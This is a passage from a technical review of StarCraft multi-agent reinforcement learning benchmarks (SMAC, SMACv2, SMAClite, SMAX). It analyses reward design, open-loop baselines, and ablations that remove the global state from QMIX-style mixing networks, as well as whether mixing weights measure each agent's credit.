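| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | Hard |
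| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | Hard |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | Hard |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | Super hard |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | Super hard |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | Super hard |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | Super hard |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | Super hard |

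The three difficulty classes reflect how well the algorithms of 2019 performed, so they don't directly measure how much coordination a battle needs. A script that sends the whole team after the nearest enemy wins 90% of battles on 2s3z but none on nine other scenarios.

At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a chosen enemy. It sees units up to a distance of 9 but can attack only up to a distance of 6, so it has to move before it can fire at an enemy it has just spotted. For each visible unit, it observes the distance, relative position, health, shields and type. The global state contains the features of every unit, the allies' cooldowns, the energy of the Medivacs, which heal other units, and every agent's last action. An agent doesn't observe any cooldowns, even its own, which it has to infer from when it last fired.

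Samvelyan and colleagues describe the enemy as StarCraft II's built-in AI on its "very difficult" setting. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) tested this on three scenarios, with allied units acting at random and a fixed random seed. Changing the difficulty setting left the rewards identical to at least ten decimal places, and removing the AI player from the game also changed nothing. The paper concludes that the built-in AI almost certainly gives no orders. Instead, a script in each map file gives the enemy units one order for the whole battle, which is to march towards a point, usually where the allies start, and attack anything they meet.

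### The reward and the win rate

SMAC gives the team one point for each point of health or shields that the enemies lose, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. It then scales these rewards to add up to 20 in a battle without healing. In 3s_vs_5z, for example, each Zealot has 150 points of health and shields, so the five have 750. Adding 50 for the kills and 200 for the win gives 1,000, so SMAC multiplies everything by 0.02. The bonus for winning is then worth 4 of the 20 points, and a team that kills four Zealots but loses the battle still earns at least 12.8.

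The default reward has no penalty for losing allied units. It also handles enemy healing badly, though accounts of the flaw differ. According to Michalski and colleagues, the team loses reward when enemies heal. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a bug that can reward the team when enemies heal. In both accounts, healing changes the reward for reasons unrelated to the agents' actions at that step, which adds noise to every agent's learning signal.

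The main measure is the win rate. Samvelyan and colleagues pause training every 10,000 time steps to play 32 test battles without random exploration. They repeat the training five times and report the median. With 32 battles, each win changes a run's score by about 3 percentage points. If a team's true win rate is 50%, the standard error of one test is about 9 points.

Rashid and colleagues define a method's final score as its highest median win rate in any of the last 250,000 steps' roughly 25 tests. If all five runs had a true win rate of 50% throughout that period, this score would typically be about 59%. A gap of a few points between two methods on one scenario is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

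### Three Stalkers against five Zealots

In 3s_vs_5z, the Zealots have to get close to hit, while the Stalkers shoot from a distance. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the Stalkers can win only by kiting: they run, turn to shoot, and run again, killing the Zealots one at a time. This takes at least 100 time steps.

Suppose the Zealots chase Stalker 1, which keeps running, while Stalker 2 stops and deals 10 points of damage and Stalker 3 wanders into a corner. The team's reward is 0.2, and all three agents learn from it. A difference reward for that step would give Stalker 2 the full 0.2 and the others nothing. That is right for Stalker 3, but it gives Stalker 1 no credit for keeping the Zealots away from Stalker 2 so that Stalker 2 can keep shooting. Since survival itself earns no reward, the retreat can gain credit only through later damage. The agents therefore have to assign credit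 over time and among themselves together.

The global state could help with part of this problem because it shows whose weapon was ready, and so who could have caused the damage. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the recurrent layer, which gives QMIX's agents memory, the agents no longer learned to kite effectively, although the layer made no difference on 3s5z. One likely reason they kited poorly is that a Stalker has to remember when it last fired.

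However, kiting doesn't require a method that divides credit. Michalski and colleagues trained independent Q-learners on their own version of this battle, and these agents also learned to kite. The Stalker with the least health even stood behind the other two when attacking.

### Agents that see only the time step

If a battle contained no randomness, a team could play it perfectly by repeating a fixed list of actions, without observing anything. SMAC has almost no randomness, because each scenario always starts with the same units in the same positions. Rashid and colleagues name two things that vary randomly between battles: the enemy's behaviour and the time a unit has to wait between shots.

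Ellis and colleagues tested how much this randomness matters by training two versions each of QMIX and MAPPO, a policy-gradient method whose central critic receives the global state during training. The normal version received the usual observations and the time step, while the open-loop version received only the time step and the agent's ID. Both versions could use the global state in training. They ran each setting three times and trained open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO hadn't fully solved.

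Open-loop MAPPO's win rate was indistinguishable from normal MAPPO's on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 27m_vs_30m it was high but well below normal MAPPO's. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, but open-loop QMIX did well there and on MMM2. The only four maps where neither method learned good open-loop play were 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

The open-loop agents did get some information about their surroundings. At every step, SMAC gives each agent a list of available actions, which includes an attack only if the target is in range. Ellis and colleagues kept this list in the experiment. An agent that always prefers attacking a certain enemy to moving east will walk east until that enemy is in range and then fire. The result shows only that good play on most maps needs very little information.

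The experiment weakens claims about partial observability. Hidden information is a problem when it can differ between situations that look the same to an agent, as with the exposed enemy and the ambush in the earlier example. If the enemy is in nearly the same place at step 20 of every battle, knowing the time step is almost as good as seeing the enemy. So a high win rate on such a map is not evidence that a method handles hidden information well.

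On a predictable map, the global state may give the mixing network little information beyond how far the battle has progressed. If removing the state lowers the win rate there, the cause may be only the loss of that timing information. If removing it makes no difference, the state could still be useful in less predictable battles. Battles vary more during training because the agents take random actions, so the state may help the agents learn even when the final policy hardly needs observations.

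Agents can face a credit assignment problem even in a predictable battle, as the example of the gunner and the scout showed. Even if they end up repeating a fixed sequence of actions, they first have to learn which of their actions help.

### Randomised battles

Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 to make such memorised sequences useless. Its scenarios have 5 to 20 allies, and each draws its units from one of StarCraft's three races: Protoss, Terran or Zerg. There are three changes:

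- **Unit types:** Each team is drawn at random from three types of unit. Two types each have a probability of 45%, and a special type, such as the Medivac, has 10%. Both sides get the same types, apart from any extra enemies.
- **Starting positions:** In some battles, the allies start at random places on one side and the enemies mirror them on the other. In the rest, the allies start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.
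- **Ranges:** Units have their true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, except that the attack range is at least 2.

An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map. To find out which of SMACv2's changes to SMAC mattered most, Ellis and colleagues reversed each one separately in five-against-five battles, using MAPPO with normal observations. With fixed starting positions, the win rate rose to nearly 100%. Using only one type of unit also made the battles considerably easier in some cases, but restoring SMAC's fixed ranges had only a small effect.

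Agents without memory performed significantly worse but still learned reasonable policies. Ellis and colleagues conclude that SMACv2 is difficult mainly because agents have to handle many different battles, and less because information is hidden.

Ellis and colleagues therefore added a separate test, the extended partial observability challenge. In its recommended setting, only the first ally to spot an enemy can see it, even if the enemy later comes within other allies' sight range. The agents also no longer receive the list of allowed actions, which would reveal enemies in range. QMIX and MAPPO both did much worse under these rules than when every ally could see the enemies in its sight range. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) says that SMACv2 itself requires agents to infer important information held by their teammates, but Ellis and colleagues designed the additional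 challenge for that purpose.

### Which features predict the team value

Ellis and colleagues also measured how much the team value depends on what is happening in the battle. They recorded battles played by trained QMIX teams. They then trained a second QMIX network to predict the original network's team values with some or all features of the observations and state set to zero. If the prediction stays accurate without a feature, the original team value probably depends little on it.

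The table shows the typical error, the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the average team value.

| Battle | All features visible | All features hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC: 27m_vs_30m | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| SMAC: 2c_vs_64zg | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| SMAC: corridor | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| SMAC: 6h_vs_8z | 5.2% | 12% |
| SMAC: 5m_vs_6m | 14% | 21% |
| SMACv2: Protoss, 5 against 5 | 6.0% | 17.9% |
| SMACv2: Terran, 5 against 5 | 9.5% | 24.3% |
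| SMACv2: Zerg, 5 against 5 | 15.7% | 33% |

Hiding everything adds at most about 7 percentage points to the error on SMAC, but 12 to 18 on the three SMACv2 battles. This supports the conclusion that SMACv2 is less predictable. Enemy health is the most important single feature. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding it triples the error to 5.5%, while hiding everything about the allies leaves the error at about 2%. The allies' last actions matter on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the error is 4.9% with their other features hidden and 7.6% when their actions are hidden too.

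Even a small percentage error can matter when an agent chooses between actions. On 3s_vs_5z, hiding every feature gives an error of only 3.7%, but in absolute terms that is 0.30, the reward for 15 points of damage, or roughly one shot from a Stalker. The choice between shooting and running can depend on differences of that size. A network can therefore predict the team's expected return well from the time step alone and still fail to capture what one agent's action contributes. The experiment also hides each feature from both the observations and the state, so it can't show whether the agents or the mixing network needed it.

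### Faster versions and newer variants

SMAC runs the full StarCraft II game, which is slow and uses a lot of memory. SMAClite, by Michalski and colleagues, replaces the game with an open-source simulation. Its plain Python version is slower than SMAC, but a version with collision avoidance in C++ takes 17% to 51% less time per step, depending on the scenario. Both versions use about 100 MB of memory, compared with 600 MB for SMAC. Marchesini and colleagues used SMAClite for their StarCraft experiments with DuelMIX and with random inputs in place of the state.

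The ranking of algorithms is largely the same in SMAClite and SMAC, but scores from the two aren't interchangeable. Attacks in SMAClite are instantaneous, so units can't dodge during an enemy's attack animation. Michalski and colleagues think this is why the best return on 2s_vs_1sc was only about 15 in SMAClite, while several algorithms reach 20 in SMAC.

On MMM2, by contrast, returns were higher in SMAClite, where the best algorithms earned nearly 25, than in SMAC, where they earned at most about 17.5. SMAClite rewards all damage, including damage to health that an enemy has regained. The trained agents exploited this by killing the enemy Medivac last and sometimes holding their fire while it healed other enemies, which prolonged the battle and let them earn more than the nominal maximum of 20.

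Michalski and colleagues also tested agents trained in SMAClite on SMAC without further training. Returns fell from 20.25 to 4.48 on corridor and from 24.63 to 6.70 on MMM2. The agents still earned more than they had at the start of training, which Michalski and colleagues take as evidence that the two benchmarks require similar skills. The drop suggests that the similarity is limited. On bane_vs_bane the agents earned 19.84 in SMAC, but they had already earned 18.97 when almost untrained.

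*JaxMARL* (2023) introduced SMAX, which represents units as discs on a flat surface and can simulate many battles at once by running on graphics processors. Half of the total return in SMAX always comes from reducing enemy health and half from winning, whereas in SMAC the share for winning depends on the scenario and is 20% on 3s_vs_5z. SMAX agents, unlike SMAC agents, also observe the weapon cooldowns of the units they can see. The global state therefore adds less to the agents' observations in SMAX, so an experiment on how useful the state is could give different results in the two benchmarks.

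SMAX has fixed and randomised battles, and researchers still use both. For example, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) tests its method on SMAX versions of 5m_vs_6m, 10m_vs_11m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and on a randomised battle with ten units.

Some newer work tests agents on tasks in which hidden information matters more. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses SMAC-Comm, a variant in which agents need to exchange messages. In one task, only a scouting unit sees the enemy, and its allies have to work out the enemy's position so that they can all attack together. Success in this task depends on what the agents tell each other as well as on how they learn from the reward.

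*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) instead examines the behaviour of trained teams. It measures statistical dependence between their observations, histories and actions to test whether a task requires agents to handle hidden information and coordinate while acting separately. The paper applies these measures to SMAC and SMACv2. It also points out that the theoretical difficulty of Dec-POMDPs doesn't mean that any particular benchmark is hard.

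### What a win rate says about credit

The win rate in the original SMAC doesn't directly measure how well a method assigns credit, though the shared reward makes credit assignment necessary and *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) calls SMAC a "rigorous benchmark" for it, among other challenges. In the battle with the gunner and the scout, a method could wrongly teach the scout that advancing helps and still win every time, as long as the gunner fires. A method that assigns credit perfectly will also keep losing if its agents never try the actions needed to win.

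Samvelyan and colleagues suspect that exploration is the bottleneck in many of SMAC's super hard scenarios. On corridor, for instance, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage together before any of them benefits. If random exploration rarely produces this formation, the agents rarely experience its benefit, and better credit assignment can do little to help them learn it.

The size and shape of the networks also affect performance. Rashid and colleagues added a layer to each agent's network in VDN and saw a large improvement on MMM2. VDN still sent every agent the same TD error, so the improvement didn't come from dividing the error differently. They also compared two mixing networks that could represent the same functions, and the one with an extra layer learned faster.

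A higher win rate is better evidence about credit assignment when the methods being compared explore in the same way, use the same agent networks and differ only in how the error reaches each agent. Even then, it is hard to separate the mixing network's effect on credit from its effect on the accuracy of the team value, because the same weights determine both.

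## Experiments that remove the state from the mixing network

An ablation removes one component of a method and keeps the rest, including the agents' networks and exploration method. Rashid and colleagues used ablations to find out why QMIX beats VDN in StarCraft. They considered two possible reasons, that QMIX's mixing network uses the global state and that it is nonlinear. Marchesini and colleagues later kept the whole architecture but replaced the state with numbers that carry no information.

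### Variants between VDN and QMIX

VDN-S adds a state-dependent bias to VDN's sum, computed by the same kind of small network as QMIX's final bias. QMIX-NS keeps a state-dependent bias and QMIX's nonlinear mixer, but uses one set of mixing weights for all states. QMIX-Lin has a single linear layer, so in each state it computes a weighted sum of the utilities plus a bias. QMIX-2Lin has both of QMIX's layers without the ELU between them. Two linear layers still compute a weighted sum plus a bias, so QMIX-2Lin can represent the same functions as QMIX-Lin.

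The last three columns of the table show how each variant's win rate compared with the others.

| Variant | Weights on the utilities | ELU | State-dependent bias | 3s5z | 2c_vs_64zg | MMM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | All equal to 1 | No | No | Below VDN-S | Below VDN-S | Below VDN-S |
| VDN-S | All equal to 1 | No | Yes | Below QMIX | Below QMIX | Below QMIX |
| QMIX-NS | Two layers, same in every state | Yes | Yes | Very poor, below VDN-S | Between VDN-S and QMIX | Between VDN-S and QMIX |
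| QMIX-Lin | One layer, state-dependent | No | Yes | Level with QMIX | Below QMIX | Below QMIX |
| QMIX-2Lin | Two layers, state-dependent | No | Yes | Close to QMIX | Slightly below QMIX | Close to QMIX |

Rashid and colleagues ran their ablations on three maps, one from each difficulty class, which they chose because QMIX beat VDN by a wide margin on them. QMIX's final win rate was 97% against VDN's 84% on 3s5z, 58% against 21% on 2c_vs_64zg, and 69% against 1% on MMM2. On six of SMAC's other 11 maps, VDN did at least as well as QMIX. The ablations can therefore help explain QMIX's lead on maps where it had one, but they don't show how much the state helps on a typical map. Later tuning raised VDN's scores considerably, so the size of the lead also depended on the training settings.

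VDN-S did better than VDN on all three maps, so a bias alone accounts for some of QMIX's advantage. This part of the gain comes from more accurate team values rather than from dividing the error differently among the agents.

Rashid and colleagues call the failure of QMIX-NS on 3s5z surprising. Its mixer can represent essentially any team value that VDN-S can. When all the inputs to its hidden units are positive, the ELU leaves them unchanged, so suitable fixed weights can reproduce a plain sum. Since QMIX-NS could have represented a solution as good as VDN-S's, its failure probably comes from how it trains. The failure isn't evidence that good play on 3s5z requires weights that change with the state.

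On the other two maps, QMIX-NS beat VDN-S, and QMIX beat QMIX-NS. The second comparison is more relevant here because the two mixers differ only in whether the weights depend on the state. Even QMIX-NS may let the state scale an agent's error slightly, if its hidden-layer biases still depend on the state.

Comparing QMIX-Lin with VDN-S isolates the effect of state-dependent weights, since neither method mixes utilities nonlinearly. Both add a bias to a sum of the agents' utilities, but QMIX-Lin first multiplies each utility by a weight. Fixed weights would not let QMIX-Lin represent anything that VDN-S cannot, because each agent's network could scale its own utility by the same amount. Any extra team values that QMIX-Lin can represent therefore come from weights that vary with the state. On 3s5z, these weights were enough to match QMIX, but QMIX already won 97% of battles there, so a better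 mixer could have raised the win rate only slightly.

### The earlier ablations

Rashid and colleagues had already tested VDN-S, QMIX-Lin and a version of QMIX-NS in 2018, with 20 training runs each. That version of QMIX-NS had no hypernetworks, so its weights and biases did not depend on the state. On two battles with mixed units, 2s_3z and 3s_5z, it did about as well as VDN or slightly better, so a learned nonlinear mixer without state information had little advantage over a plain sum.

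The trained teams also used different tactics on 3s_5z. QMIX's Zealots blocked the enemy Zealots while its Stalkers fired from a safe distance. VDN-S's units gathered near their starting positions, attacked as the enemy approached and left the Stalkers exposed. Blocking earns no reward in itself, so one might expect this difference if QMIX credited the Zealots better. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because QMIX also has a nonlinear mixer and can represent more team values than VDN-S.

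In 2018, Rashid and colleagues concluded that battles with mixed units require both the state and nonlinear mixing. The 2020 results support the need for the state more than the need for nonlinear mixing, since QMIX-Lin matched QMIX on 3s5z this time. The change may be due to the extra hidden layer in the 2020 hypernetworks, which gave QMIX-Lin more flexible weights. The 2018 experiments had also removed the nonlinear function and a layer of the mixer together, so their separate effects can't be determined from those results.

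### The learned mixing was almost linear

Rashid and colleagues plotted the team value against the agents' utilities to see whether QMIX used its nonlinear function. The map 2c_vs_64zg has only two agents, so a surface over their two utilities shows the whole mixing function at a given time step. The surface was almost flat for the vast majority of a 53-step battle and curved noticeably only near the end. Longer training didn't change this. On 3s5z, they varied one agent's utility while holding the others fixed, and the team value followed almost a straight line throughout.

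The ELU makes such a result possible. In the earlier mixer with the gunner and the scout, both hidden inputs were positive, so the whole network reduces to

$$Q_{tot} = 0.9\,Q_{\text{gunner}} + 0.1\,Q_{\text{scout}} + 1.2$$

A mixer that is linear in every state can still differ greatly from VDN, because its weights may be 0.9 and 0.1 in one state and 0.2 and 0.7 in the next. The plots therefore count against only one argument for QMIX's design, that it performs better because a nonlinear mixer can represent more team values. They don't show whether state-dependent weights help.

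The two-step game with branches worth 7 and 8 gives the opposite result. QMIX and QMIX-NS chose the better branch, while VDN, VDN-S and QMIX-Lin chose the other. VDN-S valued the best outcome at 6.40 and QMIX-Lin at 6.58. Both agents see the full state in this game, so the mixer doesn't need to supply it, but the rewards of 0, 1 and 8 need a nonlinear mixer. The mixing functions learned on SMAC suggest that such payoffs rarely matter much in its battles. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* similarly finds that the payoffs in SMAC are nearly monotonic. On 6h_vs_8z, its more expressive method differed only slightly from QMIX.

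### Why a second linear layer helps

QMIX-Lin did worse than QMIX on 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2, although the two should perform about equally if QMIX learns an almost linear function. QMIX-2Lin, which adds a second linear layer, closed most of the gap, even though the extra layer doesn't let the mixer represent any new functions. QMIX kept a slight lead on 2c_vs_64zg, the map where its learned function was sometimes nonlinear.

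Rashid and colleagues attribute the improvement to easier optimisation. A mixer with one agent and one hidden unit shows how a second layer can change the speed of learning. In a single layer, a weight $v$ multiplies the utility. If the derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ is $g$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes $v$ by $-\eta g$. With two layers, the effective weight is the product $v = w_1 w_2$, and a small step on both factors changes it by approximately

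$$\Delta v \approx -\eta\, g\,\big(w_1^2 + w_2^2\big)$$

The effective weight moves eight times as far as it would in a single layer if both factors are 2, but only half as far if both are 0.5. The extra layer therefore changes how the weight moves during training, but not which values it can reach. The exact speed-up would be different in StarCraft, because the optimiser there rescales the steps and hypernetworks produce the factors.

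Rashid and colleagues tested the explanation on a small regression task with four agents and ten states. They drew fixed utilities between −1 and 1 and a fixed target between 0 and 10 for each state, then trained only the mixing network for 2,000 steps. QMIX and QMIX-2Lin reduced the error at a similar rate, both faster than QMIX-Lin.

This task tests how quickly the networks fit numbers, not how well they assign credit. Each state has one set of utilities and one target, so a state-dependent bias could fit all ten targets without the weights. The utilities also stay fixed, so the task can't show whether a second layer sends the agents more useful errors.

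A final variant replaced the ELU with tanh, a function that flattens for large inputs of either sign. QMIX then learned a more curved mixing function, especially on 3s5z, but it learned at most slightly faster in some runs. The second layer mattered much more than the choice of nonlinear function.

### Larger networks and a different critic

QMIX has more parameters than VDN during training, and this, rather than its use of the state, might explain its advantage. Rashid and colleagues tested this by doubling the width of VDN's agent networks from 64 to 128 units and, separately, by making them deeper. Both changes improved VDN, but neither version matched QMIX with smaller agent networks. Adding a second hidden layer to the bias network in VDN-S made almost no difference.

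Wang and colleagues enlarged VDN and QMIX to about as many parameters as QPLEX and trained them on fixed sets of recorded StarCraft battles, so no method could gain an advantage by exploring better. The larger versions still didn't overcome the limits of the originals. Baisero and colleagues enlarged QMIX's mixer on SMACv2, from about 38,000 parameters to 166,000 in battles of five Protoss units against five. Across their test scenarios, the larger mixers performed much like the originals. The benefit of a mixer is therefore unlikely to come from its size alone.

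Rashid and colleagues also asked whether COMA did badly because its critic lacked QMIX's architecture. They built a critic that combined the outputs of QMIX's recurrent agent networks in a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and tested it with and without the state as input. The new architecture had little effect on COMA, and adding the state made results worse on 2s3z.

Access to the state is evidently not enough to improve a central network. But the result is weak evidence about mixing weights, because this critic received the state as an ordinary input alongside the agents' values, not through hypernetworks, and COMA trains its agents differently from QMIX.

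### Random noise and zeros in place of the state

Marchesini and colleagues left the mixers intact but replaced their state input with either random numbers between 0 and 1 or a vector of zeros. Given only zeros, a hypernetwork's output depends on its internal biases, so it produces the same mixing weights and biases at every step, though training can still adjust these values. With random numbers, the mixing weights can vary from step to step, but the variation is unrelated to the battle.

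The experiment tests their suggestion that training might not use any of the state's information. They also expected the irrelevant inputs to add noise to the team value, which might encourage exploration.

The experiments used three SMAClite maps. In 5s10z, each side has five Stalkers and ten Zealots, and in 7sz, each has seven of both. The table gives returns averaged over ten runs, on a scale with a nominal maximum of 20. The margins appear to be standard errors.

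| Method | Input | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5s10z | 7sz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | State | 16.0 ± 2.7 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 16.7 ± 1.9 |
| QMIX | Noise | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 9.2 ± 0.8 | 12.7 ± 0.3 |
| QMIX | Zeros | 11.4 ± 0.9 | 8.0 ± 0.2 | 12.0 ± 0.6 |
| Qatten | State | 12.2 ± 0.4 | 16.5 ± 1.7 | 10.7 ± 0.8 |
| Qatten | Noise | 11.8 ± 1.1 | 12.0 ± 0.6 | 11.3 ± 0.5 |
| Qatten | Zeros | 11.7 ± 1.1 | 11.9 ± 0.3 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
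| QPLEX | State | 17.4 ± 2.7 | 16.4 ± 2.4 | 16.3 ± 3.2 |
| QPLEX | Noise | 13.9 ± 1.2 | 16.4 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 0.8 |
| QPLEX | Zeros | 14.4 ± 1.2 | 17.1 ± 0.3 | 12.5 ± 1.0 |
| DuelMIX | State | 18.6 ± 0.8 | 19.0 ± 0.7 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| DuelMIX | Noise | 17.2 ± 1.5 | 19.3 ± 0.5 | 17.5 ± 1.3 |
| DuelMIX | Zeros | 17.0 ± 1.1 | 19.2 ± 0.7 | 17.9 ± 1.3 |

Removing the state lowered QMIX's return the most. The return fell on every map, and on 5s10z it dropped by about half, far more than the margins could explain. The drop on 3s5z_vs_3s6z is less certain because QMIX's results with the state varied widely between runs. DuelMIX lost no more than 1.6 points on any map. Of the 24 comparisons in the table, removing the state lowered the average return in 18, left it unchanged in one and raised it in five. All five increases were under one point and well within the margins.

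These runs used the training settings from the main experiments, which Marchesini and colleagues had chosen for the versions with the state. They then searched for better settings for QMIX and QPLEX without the state, but only on 5s10z.

| Method on 5s10z, retuned | State | Noise | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 14.5 ± 1.4 | 14.7 ± 0.1 |
| QPLEX | 16.2 ± 2.1 | 18.0 ± 0.6 | 18.3 ± 0.8 |

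Retuning recovered 80% of the performance QMIX lost when noise replaced the state, and 86% of what it lost when zeros replaced it. Most of the state's apparent benefit on this map therefore came from training settings that suited it. After retuning, QPLEX scored higher without the state than with it. The two tables give different averages for QPLEX with the state, 16.4 and 16.2. More tuning did not significantly improve Qatten or DuelMIX.

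Marchesini and colleagues summarise the retuned results as "comparable or superior performance over the stateful choice". That claim is too strong for QMIX, whose average was lower when either noise or zeros replaced the state. The 1.3-point drop with noise is within the margins, but the 1.1-point drop with zeros is more than twice the combined standard error. QPLEX's gains of about 2 points are smaller than the margin on its result with the state, so it is uncertain whether its performance was superior.

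Removing the state may have improved QPLEX's results by preventing failed runs, without making the successful ones much better. If the reported margins are standard errors over ten runs, the margin of 2.1 with the state means that individual runs had a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, compared with about 2 to 2.5 without it. Some of the runs with the state therefore probably failed badly. Baisero and colleagues also saw QPLEX become unstable in some SMACv2 scenarios, although they didn't test it without the state.

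After retuning, zeros did as well as noise for both methods, even though zeros add no random variation to the mixer. This is evidence against the idea that irrelevant inputs help by adding noise. Each agent also acts on its own utilities, so noise in the mixing weights could affect exploration only by changing the utilities that agents learn.

The returns are also an incomplete measure of success. SMAC's reward formula gives only about 1.5 of the 20 points for winning on 5s10z, and a team that leaves one enemy barely alive can still earn about 18. A difference of one or two points in average return may reflect more wins or only more damage in lost battles.

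### The two designs answer different questions

Replacing the state with zeros removes it from both the mixing weights and the biases, while the 2020 version of QMIX-NS removes it only from the weights. If performance falls with zeros, the state was useful somewhere in the mixer, but some of that use may have been in the biases. QMIX-NS therefore tests more directly whether the weights need the state.

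The 2018 version of QMIX-NS, which has no state in either place, is closer to the experiment with zeros. QMIX performed worse in both cases, but the sizes of the two drops aren't comparable because the battles, training settings and measures were different.

Tuning is a problem for all of these comparisons. Rashid and colleagues appear to have trained QMIX's variants with the same settings as QMIX. In SMAClite, a similar choice made the benefit of the state on 5s10z look six or seven times as large as in a tuned comparison when zeros replaced the state, and five times as large when noise did. A lack of separate tuning could also explain QMIX-NS's collapse on 3s5z and some of its shortfall elsewhere.

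A cleaner experiment would feed zeros to the hypernetworks that output the weights, feed the true state to those that output the biases, and retune each version. Comparing QMIX-2Lin with a two-layer linear mixer that has fixed weights and the same state-dependent bias would also help, because both would have the extra layer that eases optimisation but only QMIX-2Lin would have state-dependent weights.

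### Changing the form of the state

A replacement for the state can also make the hypernetworks easier or harder to train, regardless of the information it contains. Liao, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained QMIX on SMAC with the agents' concatenated observations in place of the global state. On 8m_vs_9m, where eight Marines fight nine, the average win rate fell as the agents saw more of the battle, from 45% at the usual sight range of 9 to 23% at 15 and 12% at 21.

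A longer sight range changes the agents' own inputs as well as the mixer's. When Liao and colleagues gave the mixer SMAC's true state instead of the agents' observations, the decline was less noticeable, which suggests that much of the problem lay in the mixer's input. In a further test, every agent could see the whole map, and they varied only the number of observations in the mixer's input. The win rate fell significantly as they added observations, even though one agent's observation already covered every unit.

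Redundant input can therefore reduce a mixer's performance even when it removes no information. This may help explain why QPLEX did well with zeros in place of the state. QPLEX feeds the state into several networks, including one that uses attention, and a constant input leaves them much less to learn. Marchesini and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The order in which the state lists the units can also make learning harder. Swapping two identical Marines in the list changes nothing about the battle, but an ordinary hypernetwork has to learn this from experience. *SPECTra* (2025) uses a hypernetwork whose output is the same for any order, and attributes a significant improvement in SMACv2 battles of ten units against eleven to this change. The mixer still receives the state, so the result concerns how to process the state.

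When the true state isn't available, *SIDE* (2021) infers a substitute from past information and uses it to compute the mixing weights. Comparing mixing networks that receive such a substitute, the true state, or zeros could show how much of the state's benefit comes from information that the agents' histories don't contain.

### The missing test on SMACv2

No published experiment appears to have removed the state from QMIX's mixer on SMACv2. Such an experiment would be especially informative because SMACv2 battles vary too much for the time step to substitute for the state.

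The nearest evidence comes from Baisero and colleagues, who compared VDN with the additive version of QFIX built on VDN. Across nine SMACv2 scenarios with five runs each, the QFIX version clearly outperformed VDN overall. In battles with five Protoss units on each side, its mixer had about 20,000 parameters, roughly half as many as QMIX's.

The improvement can't come from dividing the error among agents, because this version sends every agent the same error, as VDN does. State information can evidently help on SMACv2 in other ways. But VDN lacks both QFIX's state-dependent bias and its weight, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the improvement. Testing VDN-S in the same nine scenarios would show how much the bias helps on its own.

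## Whether mixing weights measure each agent's contribution

The ablations compare win rates, so they can suggest that state-dependent weights help, but not why they help. Later papers often treat QMIX's mixing weights as a measure of how much each agent contributes. For example, *NA²Q* (2023) writes the team value of several methods as a weighted sum and calls each weight a credit that expresses how much its term contributes. But a weight can improve the fit without measuring a contribution, because very different weights can produce the same team value.

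### Equal weights with unequal contributions

The earlier mixer with the gunner and the scout reduces to 0.9 times the gunner's utility, plus 0.1 times the scout's, plus 1.2. Suppose training had instead made the gunner's utilities nine times as large and its weight one-ninth as large.

| | Gunner's weight | Gunner's utilities (fire, hold) | Weight × gap | Scout's weight | Scout's utilities (advance, stay) | Weight × gap |
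|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 5, 1 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3, 2 | 0.1 |
| Rescaled | 0.1 | 45, 9 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3, 2 | 0.1 |

Every joint action has the same team value in both versions, and each agent prefers the same actions. The prediction errors are therefore identical, so no amount of data could show which version is right. Yet the gunner's weight is nine times the scout's in one version and equal to it in the other. QMIX's nonlinear mixer has the same ambiguity, because multiplying an agent's utilities by nine and dividing its column of $W_1(s)$ by nine leaves the inputs to the hidden units unchanged.

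A better candidate for an agent's contribution is its weight times the gap between the utilities of two actions:

$$w_a(s)\,\big[\,Q_a(\tau^a,u^a) - Q_a(\tau^a,\tilde{u}^a)\,\big]$$

In a linear mixer, this is the predicted change in team value if agent $a$ had taken $\tilde{u}^a$ while its teammates kept their actions. The comparison is the same as in a difference reward, but it uses the learned team value instead of a simulator. With a nonlinear mixer, one can compute the change in $Q_{tot}$ directly.

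The result is only as accurate as the team value. In the earlier game with rewards of 2, 1 and 8, for example, it would not reflect the drop in reward when one agent switches to B alone.

VDN can assign credit correctly even though all its weights are 1. In the battle with the gunner and the scout, the gaps between their utilities are 10 and 0 respectively, which are their true contributions.

The weights do affect how quickly the agents learn. With a TD error of 4, a step size of 0.1 and utilities stored in a table, one update to the gunner's utility raises the team value by 0.324 in the original version and by 0.004 in the rescaled one. A weight therefore measures how strongly the TD error changes an agent's utility, not how much the agent's action matters.

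Changes in a single agent's weight are also easier to interpret than differences between agents. If two states look the same to an agent, its utilities are the same in both, so any rescaling of those utilities changes both weights by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

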